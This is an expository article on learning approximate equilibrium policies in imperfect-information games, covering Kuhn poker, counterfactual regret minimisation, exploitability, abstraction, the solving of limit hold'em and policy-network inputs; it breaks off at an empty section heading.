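# Learning approximate equilibrium policies with neural networks instead of tables

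## Games, equilibria and policies

In game theory, a policy gives the probability of each action in every situation a player can meet. An equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. Most work on computing equilibria concerns two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Two-player poker is the usual test case, and *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) lists network security, radar jamming and aerial combat among the applications. For a small game, a computer can calculate the probabilities almost exactly and store them in a table. A large game has too many situations for this, so researchers train a neural network, a function with adjustable numerical parameters, to produce the probabilities instead.

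### Why a good policy may have to randomise

In rock-paper-scissors, the winner of a round takes one point from the loser, and a tie leaves the scores unchanged. A player who always picks rock loses a point every round to an opponent who always picks paper. Milder preferences can also be exploited. If a player picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always picks paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, gaining an average of 1/4 point per round. Only picking all three moves with equal probability prevents the opponent from gaining points on average, because every reply then wins, loses and ties equally often.

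Choosing each action in the right proportion is not enough if the order is predictable. Someone who rotates through rock, paper and scissors uses each a third of the time but loses every round to an opponent who has noticed the pattern. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, found that people's choices also cycled, and explained the cycles by a tendency to react to the last win, loss or tie. Language models have a similar weakness. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, had six of them play a version of matching pennies, a two-action game in which one player wants the choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Four of the six remained predictable even when they could use a random-number tool. Foster picked the best fixed reply to one half of their answers and tested it on the other half, where it earned about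 4 to 14 percent more than the opponent's equilibrium payoff.

The drawback of playing equal thirds is that it earns zero on average against every opponent, even one who always picks rock. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025) notes that the only way to do better than chance is to exploit patterns in the opponent's moves. A player who departs from equal thirds to do this becomes exploitable too.

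### Kuhn poker

Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* describes a game that includes bluffing but is small enough to write out on one page. The deck has three cards, which later writers call the Jack, the Queen and the King. Each of the two players puts one chip in the pot (the ante) and draws a card, and the third card stays face down. The first player then either checks (passes without betting) or bets one chip.

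- After a check, the second player can check too, and the higher card wins one chip from the other player. Or the second player can bet, and the first player must fold, losing the ante, or call by matching the bet, in which case the higher card wins two chips.
- After an opening bet, the second player folds or calls on the same terms.

Six deals and five betting sequences make thirty possible plays. The first player decides at the start, and again if they check and the second player bets. The second player decides after the first player's check or bet. Each player can hold any of three cards at either decision point, which makes six distinct situations per player and twelve in total.

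### What a player knows

The true state of a game contains everything, including what is hidden. Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making*, describe play as a sequence of true states. After each move every player receives an observation, part of it public (a bet on the table) and part of it private (the card in one's hand). One observation is usually too little to act on. A player's information state is the whole record of what that player has seen and done so far, the definition that *Revisiting Game Representations* (2021) also uses:

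$$s_i = (o^0, a^0, o^1, a^1, \ldots, o^t)$$

where $o$ stands for player $i$'s observations and $a$ for the same player's actions. Many papers write "infoset" or "infostate".

Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker holds the Queen and checks, and the second player holds the King and bets. The true state includes the King. The first player's latest observation is only that the opponent has bet. The first player's information state is "I drew the Queen, I checked, the opponent bet", which fits two true states because the opponent could hold the Jack or the King. The first player cannot tell these states apart and so must use the same action probabilities in both. A policy $\pi_i$ therefore gives the probability $\pi_i(a \mid s_i)$ of each action $a$ at each information state $s_i$, and the probabilities at each $s_i$ add up to one.

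This definition of the information state assumes perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they saw or did. Kovařík and colleagues point out that no real game against people can force a player to forget. Perfect recall matters because it makes two ways of randomising equally powerful. A player can randomly choose a complete plan before the game, covering every situation, or randomly choose an action at each information state. In Kuhn poker, each player has six information states with two actions each, so the first method needs a distribution over $2^6 = 64$ plans, while the second needs only six probabilities. Kuhn proved the equivalence in 1953, and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives it as the reason why learning methods that adjust action probabilities can be used on such games.

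Without perfect recall, the equivalence can fail. For example, suppose a player must choose left or right twice, wants the choices to match but be unpredictable, and forgets the first choice before making the second. If the player tosses one coin to pick between the plans "left, left" and "right, right", the choices always match, but if the player tosses a coin at each choice, they match only half the time. Garrido-Merchán adds that a network that receives only the current observation is forgetful in this way, even when the game itself has perfect recall.

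### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

Write $u_i(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ for the average payoff to player $i$ when the players follow $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. In a zero-sum game $u_2 = -u_1$. A best response to a fixed opponent is a policy that earns the most against that opponent; for the first player,

$$\mathrm{BR}_1(\pi_2) = \arg\max_{\pi_1'} u_1(\pi_1', \pi_2).$$

A pair $(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium if each policy is a best response to the other. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every finite game has at least one, provided that players may randomise. Computation seldom lands on one exactly, so the working notion is the epsilon-Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating alone:

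$$u_1(\pi_1', \pi_2) \le u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \pi_1',$$

and likewise for the second player. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives back the Nash equilibrium.

Kuhn found every equilibrium of the three-card game. The table below gives the probability of putting in a chip, by betting or calling, at each of the twelve information states.

| Card | First player, opening | First player, after check and bet | Second player, after a check | Second player, after a bet |
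|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | $\alpha$ | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Queen | 0 | $\alpha + 1/3$ | 0 | 1/3 |
| King | $3\alpha$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In equilibrium, the first player bluffs with the Jack with probability $\alpha$, which can be anything from 0 to 1/3, and bets the King three times as often. The second player has only one equilibrium strategy, which includes bluffing with the Jack one time in three. The first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, which Kuhn attributes to having to take the initiative.

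The second player's probability of 1/3 makes the first player indifferent between calling and folding when he has checked with the Queen and faces a bet. The second player is equally likely to have drawn the Jack or the King, always bets the King, and bets the Jack with probability $b$. Folding loses 1. Calling wins 2 against the Jack and loses 2 against the King, so its average is $(2b - 2)/(b + 1)$, which equals $-1$ when $b = 1/3$. If the second player bluffed more often, the first player would always call with the Queen, and if less often, always fold. Equilibrium probabilities often arise this way, with each player mixing actions so that the other is indifferent.

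Exploitability measures how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium. It is the average over the players of what each could gain by switching to a best response, and in a zero-sum game it comes to

$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \frac{\max_{\pi_1'} u_1(\pi_1', \pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2')}{2}.$$

Exploitability is zero exactly when the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. Some papers instead report NashConv, the sum of the two players' gains from switching to a best response, which is twice the exploitability. A pair of policies with exploitability $e$ is always a $2e$-Nash equilibrium, since at worst one player has the whole gain. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who both always pick rock have exploitability 1, the highest possible in the game.

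If the second player in Kuhn poker follows the table but never bluffs with the Jack, they bet after a check only when they hold the King. The first player can then safely fold every Queen to a bet, and can open by betting every King. Averaged over the six deals, this best response earns the first player $+1/18$ a hand instead of $-1/18$, so one wrong entry out of twelve gives the first player the advantage that the second player had. If the first player's policy comes from the table, the exploitability of the pair is $(1/18 + 1/18)/2 = 1/18$, or about 0.056 chips a hand.

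### Why a zero-sum equilibrium is safe

Suppose one player had to announce a policy in advance and the other could then pick the most damaging reply. In rock-paper-scissors without randomising, whoever announces loses a point. If players may randomise, announcing costs nothing, and this holds in every finite two-player zero-sum game. It is the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928:

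$$\max_{\pi_1} \min_{\pi_2} u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \min_{\pi_2} \max_{\pi_1} u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2) = v.$$

The number $v$ is the value of the game to the first player: 0 in rock-paper-scissors, $-1/18$ in Kuhn poker.

An equilibrium policy is safe against any opponent. At an equilibrium $(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*)$ the first player earns $v$. Because $\pi_2^*$ is a best response to $\pi_1^*$, no other reply can make the first player earn less, so $u_1(\pi_1^*, \pi_2) \ge v$ for every $\pi_2$. By the same reasoning, the first player can never earn more than $v$ against $\pi_2^*$. A player who follows an exact equilibrium and takes each seat half the time therefore earns at least $v$ in one seat and at least $-v$ in the other, and so at least breaks even on average. With exploitability $e$, the average loss is at most $e$ per game.

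In a two-player zero-sum game, policies taken from different equilibria also form an equilibrium. Suppose one research group takes the first player's policy from one equilibrium, and another group takes the second player's policy from a different one. The first player's policy guarantees an expected payoff of at least $v$, and the second player's policy limits that payoff to at most $v$, so it is exactly $v$ and neither player can do better by changing policy. In Kuhn poker, every permitted $\alpha$ gives a first-player policy that forms an equilibrium with the same second-player policy. Nash called this property interchangeability and showed that it can fail outside zero-sum games, using an example in which two players earn 1 each if their choices match and lose 10 each if they do not.

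An equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum average payoff, but it can earn much less than a best response against a flawed opponent. Against the second player who never bluffs, an equilibrium first player earns $-1/18$, whatever $\alpha$ is, while the best response earns $+1/18$. The equilibrium policy profits only from moves that are bad against it, such as checking a King when a Queen would sometimes have called a bet. To measure how much a player can win by exploiting opponents' faults, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a network that reads the earlier hands of a session to play Kuhn poker against a set of deliberately flawed opponents. It won about 0.38 big blinds a hand from them (the big blind is poker's standard betting unit), whereas a comparison network, trained only against its own earlier versions, won about 0.03. However, a policy fitted to one opponent's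 faults can lose heavily to a different opponent, so equilibrium is the better target when nobody knows who the opponent will be.

### Two ways to store a policy

A tabular policy has a separate row of probabilities for every information state. Kuhn poker needs twelve rows, and an algorithm can correct the row for "Jack, after a check" without changing the other eleven. In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) ran counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the standard tabular algorithm, on Leduc Hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. The resulting policy covers 936 information states and has exploitability below one millionth.

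A policy network has no rows. It takes in a description of the information state as a list of numbers, combines them with its parameters $\theta$, and puts out a score $z_\theta(s, a)$ for each legal action. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_\theta(s, a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{z_\theta(s, b)}}.$$

All information states share the same parameters $\theta$, so changing $\theta$ to make a bet more likely with the Jack generally also shifts the probabilities for the Queen and the King.

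Kuhn poker shows how a network can be too simple to represent an equilibrium policy. Suppose a network encodes the Jack, Queen and King as 1, 2 and 3, gives checking a score of zero and betting a score of $w \times \text{card} + c$, and can adjust only $w$ and $c$. At equilibrium, after a check, the second player bets with probability 1/3 with the Jack, 0 with the Queen and 1 with the King. No choice of $w$ and $c$ comes close to this policy, because the network's betting probability cannot fall and then rise as the card gets higher. A network with more layers can follow that pattern, but its output still tends to differ slightly from the values in the exact table. This difference is the function approximation error. When Caen and colleagues trained a network to copy their Leduc table, it agreed with the table on 96 percent of actions.

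Unlike a table, a network can produce a policy for information states that never came up in training. Rudolph and colleagues argue that this makes small and large games different problems. In a small game, the network needs precise probabilities at a few information states that recur often, while in a large game it needs to play well, though not necessarily close to the equilibrium probabilities, at a vast number of states it never saw in training.

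The choice between a table and a neural network depends on how large a game a table can handle and how a network should be trained when there is no exact table for it to copy. It also depends on how much of the safety of an exact equilibrium the network's designers can still promise, since correcting its policy in one situation can cause an error in another.

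## Solving a game with a table, and where tables stop

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which dates from 2007, starts from a table in which every action is equally likely. It plays the two players' policies against each other for many rounds and corrects the rows after each round. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, 2019) calls variants of CFR the most successful family of algorithms for games with hidden information. Running CFR requires the complete rules of the game, including the odds of every deal.

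### One round of CFR

A history is the full sequence of deals and moves so far, hidden ones included, and one information state usually covers several. Let $\rho_{-i}(h)$ be the probability that chance and the opponent make their part of the moves leading to history $h$. Let $u_i(h, a)$ be player $i$'s average payoff if that player takes action $a$ at $h$ and both players then follow their current policies. The counterfactual value of action $a$ at information state $s$ is

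$$v_i(s, a) = \sum_{h \in s} \rho_{-i}(h)\, u_i(h, a),$$

and the value of the current policy there is $v_i(s) = \sum_a \pi_i(a \mid s)\, v_i(s, a)$. The formula leaves out player $i$'s own probability of heading towards $s$, as if the player had tried to get there, which explains the word "counterfactual". A row therefore still receives corrections when the player's current policy never leads to it.

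The regret of an action in round $t$ is the amount by which it would have beaten the current policy, and the program adds these amounts up over the rounds:

$$R^T(s, a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( v_i^t(s, a) - v_i^t(s) \right).$$

A rule called regret matching turns the totals into the next round's probabilities. It ignores actions with negative regret and plays the others in proportion to their regret:

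$$\pi_i^{T+1}(a \mid s) = \frac{\max(R^T(s, a), 0)}{\sum_b \max(R^T(s, b), 0)}.$$

Regrets of 4, 1 and −2 give probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0. If no action has positive regret, the usual choice is to play every action with equal probability.

Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker holds the Queen, checks and then faces a bet. In round 1, each available action has probability 1/2. The opponent holds the Jack in one of the six possible deals and the King in another, and bets half the time, so each of these two histories has weight 1/12. Folding loses 1 chip in both, for a counterfactual value of −1/6. Calling wins 2 chips against the Jack and loses 2 against the King, for a value of 0. The even mix is worth −1/12, so calling has regret 1/12 and folding has regret −1/12. In round 2, the first player always calls in this situation.

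With the same arithmetic at the other rows, the second player bets every Jack and every King after a check in round 2. The first player always opens with a bet when holding the Queen, which no equilibrium policy does. The first player now never checks the Queen, but the row for "Queen, checked, facing a bet" still gets its update. Each history has weight 1/6, folding is worth −1/3, and calling is worth 0. The running totals become 1/12 for calling and −5/12 for folding.

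Policies from single rounds can swing back and forth like this, and the theory of ordinary CFR gives no assurance about the last one. The assurance covers the average policy, which weights each round by $\rho_i^t(s)$, the player's own probability of making the moves that lead to $s$:

$$\bar{\pi}_i(a \mid s) = \frac{\sum_t \rho_i^t(s)\, \pi_i^t(a \mid s)}{\sum_t \rho_i^t(s)}.$$

In the example, round 1 has weight 1/2, the probability of the opening check, and round 2 has weight 0, so after two rounds the average policy still calls half the time. An unweighted average would call three quarters of the time, because it would count round 2, in which the player never reached the decision. With the weights, playing the average policy earns exactly as much as drawing one of the $T$ rounds at random before the game and following that round's policy to the end.

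### Why low regret gives an equilibrium

Suppose that after $T$ rounds neither player could have earned more than $\varepsilon$ extra per round with any single fixed policy. Write $w = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t u_1(\pi_1^t, \pi_2^t)$ for the first player's average payoff over the rounds. Since $\bar{\pi}_2$ earns the same as a random draw from the second player's past policies, the first player's low regret means that

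$$u_1(\pi_1', \bar{\pi}_2) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t u_1(\pi_1', \pi_2^t) \le w + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \pi_1'.$$

The second player's average payoff is $-w$, so by the same reasoning

$$u_1(\bar{\pi}_1, \pi_2') \ge w - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \pi_2'.$$

Setting $\pi_2' = \bar{\pi}_2$ in the second line gives $u_1(\bar{\pi}_1, \bar{\pi}_2) \ge w - \varepsilon$. No $\pi_1'$ can earn more than $2\varepsilon$ above this, and the same holds for the second player with the roles exchanged, so the average policies are a $2\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. Their exploitability is half the distance between the payoffs given by the two players' best responses. Those payoffs are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, so exploitability is at most $\varepsilon$. The proof requires a zero-sum game to turn the second player's regret into a minimum for the first player's payoff.

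It remains to show that the regret becomes small. With regret matching, the total regret at one information state after $T$ rounds is at most $\Delta\sqrt{|A|\,T}$, where $\Delta$ is the range of payoffs and $|A|$ the number of actions. The creators of CFR proved that a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the regrets at that player's information states. If there are $N_i$ of them, the average regret per round is at most

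$$\frac{N_i\, \Delta \sqrt{|A|}}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

This is the reason a table can treat each row separately and still arrive at an equilibrium of the whole game.

The bound is very loose. In Leduc Hold'em each player has 468 information states with up to three actions, and can win or lose at most 13 chips, so $\Delta = 26$. After a million rounds the formula allows an average regret of 21 chips a hand, although a player can lose only 13. In practice, Caen and colleagues obtained their near-exact table with that many rounds. The theorem proves that the method converges, but finding out how close it is to equilibrium after a given number of rounds requires calculating the best responses directly.

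### Cheaper rounds

A full round of CFR goes through every history in the game. Sampled CFR, or Monte Carlo CFR, goes through only a few and scales up the regrets it finds. If a program visits an information state in one round out of ten and the exact regret there is 0.2, it adds 2 on the visit and nothing in the other nine rounds, which averages 0.2 per round.

Brown and colleagues use a variant called external sampling. The program updates one player at a time, trying all of that player's actions and drawing a single move at random wherever the opponent or chance acts. In Kuhn poker, a pass for a first player with the Queen always reaches the opening decision. It reaches the decision after a check and a bet only if the sampled reply to the check is a bet, so it updates at most two of the twelve rows. Sampling adds noise, but with probability $1 - \delta$ the regret stays within $1 + \sqrt{2/\delta}$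 times the bound for full rounds, which is a factor of about 7 for 95 percent confidence.

CFR+ is a different improvement that keeps the full rounds. Its main change, described by Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015) in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold’em*, is to reset negative regret totals to zero after every round. Suppose the totals are 4, 1 and −2, and the opponent's play then shifts so that the third action beats the current policy by 1 in every round. Ordinary regret matching needs three rounds before that action's total is positive and the policy starts to play it. CFR+ starts from 4, 1 and 0, so it needs only one round. CFR+ also updates the players in turn and gives later rounds more weight in the average. Tammelin and colleagues proved that its worst-case bound is as good as CFR's and found it far faster in practice.

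### Other exact methods

Linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, can solve a zero-sum game directly. The oldest version uses a matrix with one row for each complete plan of one player and one column for each complete plan of the other. This works for Kuhn poker, where each player has 64 plans, but Leduc Hold'em has more than $10^{86}$, too many for such a matrix, according to *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues).

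The sequence form avoids the plans by using one variable for each sequence of a player's own actions, equal to the product of the probabilities of those actions. Each player in Kuhn poker needs 13 such variables, counting the empty sequence. Computing time then grows polynomially with the size of the game tree, the branching diagram of all histories. In 2005 Gilpin and Sandholm used the method on Rhode Island Hold'em, a poker game invented for research, which has 3.94 million information states once equivalent ones are merged. Bowling and colleagues explain that the memory needed for efficient linear programming methods grows with the square of the number of information states, while the memory for CFR grows in direct proportion. By 2012, researchers had used CFR to solve simplified poker games with 38 billion information states.

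Games without hidden information allow a simpler table. In a fully observed Markov game, both players see the current state $x$, choose actions at the same time, receive a payoff and move to a new state. Value iteration stores one number $V(x)$ per state and repeatedly replaces it with the value of a small one-step game:

$$V(x) \leftarrow \max_{p} \min_{q} \sum_{a, b} p(a)\, q(b) \Big( r(x, a, b) + \gamma \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x, a, b)\, V(x') \Big),$$

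where $p$ and $q$ are the players' action probabilities, $r$ is the first player's immediate payoff, $P$ gives the odds of the next state and $\gamma < 1$ discounts later payoffs. Value iteration belongs to dynamic programming. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that such methods approach the solution at a geometric rate but have to update all states in every sweep.

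Value iteration cannot be applied in the same way to poker's information states, because they have no fixed value. Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker checks with the Queen and then faces a bet. The player's expected payoff is −1 if the opponent bluffs with one Jack in three, and 0 if the opponent bluffs with every Jack. This value depends on how the opponent plays hands that the first player cannot see, so a solver has to work on the whole game at once.

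There are exact methods for solving two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall that are efficient relative to the size of the game tree. (No comparable method is known for finding Nash equilibria of general-sum games.) But the tree grows very quickly with the length of the game. In heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes, a table that merges equivalent hands needs 1,352 rows for the first betting round, 90 million for the second, 35 billion for the third and 14 trillion for the fourth.

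### Counting the rows

The size of a game can be counted in positions, histories or information states. A position is the current arrangement of the pieces or cards, regardless of the order of moves that produced it. These counts differ widely in phantom tic-tac-toe, where players do not see each other's marks. The game has the same 5,478 reachable board positions as ordinary tic-tac-toe. Rudolph and colleagues give it 19.9 billion states, which are histories in the sense used here, and 6 million information states, which is the length of the table.

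| Game | Histories | Information states |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 24 | 12 |
| Leduc Hold'em | 3,780 | 936 |
| Liar's dice, two five-sided dice each | 236 million | 15.7 million |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million |
| Dark hex, 3×3 board | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million |
| Abrupt dark hex, 3×3 board | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million |
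| Flop hold'em | over $10^{12}$ | over $10^9$ |
| Limit hold'em | $3.16 \times 10^{17}$ | $3.19 \times 10^{14}$ |
| Stratego | about $10^{535}$ | over $10^{33}$ |

Only some counts of histories include finished games; the poker counts here include only points where a player must act. Dark hex is a connection game with hidden moves. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who picks an occupied cell loses the turn instead of choosing again. Flop hold'em is limit hold'em that ends after the second betting round.

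Even for Leduc Hold'em, the literature gives two counts of the information states. The game has 6 betting situations in the first round and 30 in the second. A player who distinguishes all six cards can see 6 private cards in the first round and 30 ordered pairs of private and public cards in the second, for a total of $6 \times 6 + 30 \times 30 = 936$ information states. Suits never affect who wins, however, and a player who looks only at ranks sees 3 cards and 9 pairs, which gives $6 \times 3 + 30 \times 9 = 288$, the number Bowling and colleagues use.

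Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, counts the information states in limit hold'em in the same way. Nearly all of them are in the last betting round, where one player has 56 billion possible views of the cards and there are 5,670 possible betting sequences. Each of these information states is consistent with 990 histories, one for each pair of cards the opponent could hold from the 45 unseen. Hands that differ only by a relabelling of the suits are strategically identical, so treating them as the same loses nothing and reduces the total by a factor of 23, to $1.38 \times 10^{13}$.

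The figure usually quoted for Stratego, $10^{535}$, estimates the histories in its game tree and not the rows of a table. The rules give a minimum for the rows. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of twelve kinds on 40 squares, and the number of different arrangements is

$$\frac{40!}{8!\,6!\,5!\,4!\,4!\,4!\,3!\,2!} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{33}.$$

The player who moves first therefore has $1.4 \times 10^{33}$ information states before any piece has moved.

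### Memory, time and data

CFR stores two numbers for each action, its total regret and its running average probability. With three actions and 4 bytes per number, a row takes 24 bytes. A billion rows, about the size of flop hold'em, take 24 gigabytes and fit in the memory of a good desktop computer. With $10^{14}$ rows, the table takes 2.4 petabytes. For Stratego, the rows for the opening move alone would take 14 billion billion times that much.

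Merging equivalent hands makes the table for limit hold'em considerably smaller. Johanson counts an average of 2.6 actions per row and calculates that the table needs 523 terabytes with 8-byte numbers, or half that with 4-byte numbers. The finished policy would take 33 terabytes if stored without regrets, at one byte per probability. A large computing centre can hold a table of this size, so memory alone does not rule out limit hold'em.

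Computing time grows with the number of rows multiplied by the number of rounds. A machine that updates a billion rows per second needs 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, for one round over $10^{14}$ rows. A thousand rounds would take more than three years. Adding processors reduces this time almost proportionally, because different parts of the tree need little communication. Sampling shortens each round but requires more rounds.

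Data is a separate constraint when a program learns from games it plays instead of sweeping through the whole tree. The program learns nothing about table rows it never visits. Rudolph and colleagues gave each of their training runs 10 million steps. In abrupt dark hex, a run of that length can visit at most 37 percent of the 27.3 million information states, so a table trained on it would keep at least 17 million rows at their starting values. Coverage would be far lower in limit hold'em. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play 61 million hands. If each hand brought ten new decisions, the player would have met about two in a million of the game's information states.

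More disks and processors do not remove this constraint. Experience with a pair of nines has to affect play with a pair of tens, and separate rows do not allow that. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, argue that CFR-style methods are difficult to use in Stratego and the Chinese card game Dou Dizhu because the amount of private information, the length of the games and the number of actions make it hard to expand the game tree from any position.

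### The solution of limit hold'em

In 2015, Bowling and colleagues solved heads-up limit hold'em with a table. It was the first nontrivial hidden-information game played competitively by people to be solved, and it had about a thousand times as many information states as any hidden-information game solved before. In 1997, two leading researchers had written that solving full-scale poker would probably never be possible.

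With 4-byte numbers, the regrets and the average policy would have taken 262 terabytes. The team scaled the values and rounded them to whole numbers, since the target accuracy did not need more digits. They then sorted the hands so that similar ones were adjacent. As Tammelin and colleagues explain, neighbouring hands tend to have similar regrets, so a program can predict each value from earlier ones and store only the prediction error, which compresses far better. The regrets shrank by a factor of about 13, to less than 11 terabytes, and the policy by a factor of about 28, to less than 6 terabytes.

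The computation ran on 200 machines with 24 processor cores each. One machine handled the start of the game, and the others shared 110,565 pieces, one for each combination of early betting and first three public cards. Each machine read a piece from its disk, decompressed it, updated it with CFR+ and wrote it back. A sweep through the whole game took 61 minutes, at nearly 4 billion rows a second. Over 1,579 sweeps and 68.5 days, the job used 900 core-years of processor time and 10.9 terabytes of disk.

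The final policy has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game. Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved on statistical grounds. A single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so over the 61 million hands of the imaginary lifetime above, an average loss of up to about one thousandth of a big blind per game could be mistaken for bad luck, even if the opponent played a perfect best response throughout. The calculation also shows that the dealer wins between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per game under perfect play. These limits come from playing each half of the policy against a best response, and the exploitability is half the distance between them.

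The proof about average policies does not account for this result. The extended version, *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017), reports that the team computed an average policy, found it more exploitable than the policy from the last round, and discarded it. The assurance comes from measuring the last policy's exploitability. This requires computing an exact best response over the entire game, which researchers had made feasible for limit hold'em only in 2011.

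With compression, running CFR directly on limit hold'em took ten weeks, a decade before Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote in *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* that the table's 523 terabytes make this physically impossible. Their claim is too strong even for an uncompressed table. The approach does not extend to much larger games, though. A game with a thousand times as many rows would need about 11 petabytes of disk after equally good compression and, with the same number of sweeps, 900,000 core-years.

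### Abstraction

Before 2015, programs for limit hold'em solved a smaller game and used its policy in the real one. Abstraction makes a game smaller by grouping similar information states into one row or by removing some of the actions. Wolf (2025), in *Monopoly Deal*, went further and changed the rules of a card game, leaving three colours of property and few kinds of action card. The tables then fit in the memory of one workstation, and CFR converged within twenty minutes. However, the policy it found is for the modified game.

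Grouping states loses information unless the states are strategically identical, as with relabelled suits. Fu and colleagues give an example from Texas hold'em. In one hand, a player holds the nine and ace of spades, and the public cards are the nine of hearts and the jack and queen of spades. The second hand is the same except that tens replace the nines. Both players have a pair and need one more spade for a flush, but the king of spades would give the second player a royal flush, the best hand in the game. If the two hands share a row in the table, the policy cannot play them differently, but if they have separate rows, the program must learn mostly the same thing twice.

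Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) showed in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* that a finer grouping does not always give a better policy, although for years the teams that solved the largest abstract games tended to win the annual computer poker competition. They used Leduc Hold'em, which is small enough to measure every policy exactly, and solved versions in which one or both players could not tell certain cards apart. They then computed how much the first player's policy would lose to a best response in the full game, in thousandths of a small bet per hand.

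When neither player could tell a Jack from a Queen, the first player's policy had an exploitability of 272. When the first player could tell all the cards apart and only the opponent still confused Jacks with Queens, the exploitability of the first player's policy rose 28 percent, to 349.

This happens because the solver finds a policy that is hard to beat for an opponent in the abstract game, who cannot tell a Jack from a Queen. With more information, the first player can adapt more closely to that limited opponent, but a real opponent can tell the cards apart. Waugh and colleagues also proved that the problem disappears if the opponent keeps the full view of the game, because the solver then minimises the true worst-case loss, and a finer grouping only gives it more policies to choose from. In their experiments with such an opponent, the first player's exploitability fell from 219 when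 it could not distinguish any of the cards, to 69 when it confused only Jacks and Queens, to zero with the full view. In a large game, however, giving even one player the full view usually makes the table too big again.

Results from limit hold'em programs suggest that this matters at full scale too. Bowling and colleagues list a 2011 competition program with an exploitability of 106 thousandths of a big blind per game. In 2012 a different algorithm searched the same abstract game for the policy with the lowest exploitability in the real game, and found one at 37. So at least 65 percent of the earlier program's weakness came from choosing the wrong policy within the abstraction rather than from the coarseness of the groups.

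Match results did not reveal such faults. For its 2009 entry, the University of Alberta team used a much finer abstraction than in 2008 and solved it in separate fragments, using a method without guarantees. The 2009 entry lost 19 thousandths of a big blind per game to the near-perfect policy of 2015, while the 2008 entry lost 23. But the 2009 entry was more exploitable, at 441 thousandths of a big blind per game compared with 267 for the 2008 entry.

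Some recent work relaxes the grouping of information states. Fu and colleagues let each information state mix several shared policies in its own fixed proportions, so that two similar hands get similar but not identical play. In their poker experiments, this gave lower exploitability than ordinary grouping with the same memory. A designer still has to choose the proportions before the game is solved, and Brown and colleagues point out that any such choice is circular, because knowing which information states to treat alike requires knowing the equilibrium. Their method, Deep CFR, trains a neural network to predict regrets, and the training determines which states the network treats alike. For flop hold'em, which has a billion information states, the network has 98,948 parameters and takes up about 400 kilobytes, compared with 24 gigabytes for the table.

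## What the network takes in and puts out

A policy network takes numbers as input, so its designer has to encode every information state, however long the record, as a list or grid of fixed size. The latest observation alone is rarely enough. In Generals.io, an online war game on a grid, players see only the squares they own and the squares next to those. A player who spots the enemy base and later loses sight of it still knows where to attack, but a network that receives only the current view has no input showing where the base is.

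### Supplying the past

In a short game, the input can include the whole record of play. A betting round in limit hold'em has at most six actions, so the designer can reserve one slot for each and leave the unused slots empty. Information states that require different play then have different inputs. For longer games, a transformer (the type of network behind language models) can take in the full sequence of moves, but the computation a standard transformer needs grows with the square of the sequence's length.

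A recurrent network instead works through the game step by step and carries a memory vector forward:

$$m_t = f_\theta(m_{t-1}, a^{t-1}, o^t).$$

The vector is the same size on turn 500 as on turn 5, so every move takes the same amount of computation. But the network has to learn during training what to store, which is difficult when an observation becomes useful only hundreds of moves later.

Designers can also write the memory rules themselves, for example to keep a map of where enemy units last appeared. These rules need no learning, but the network then gives the same action probabilities in any two information states with the same summary. A hand-built summary is therefore a form of abstraction, and the player may lose perfect recall.

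### From scores to probabilities

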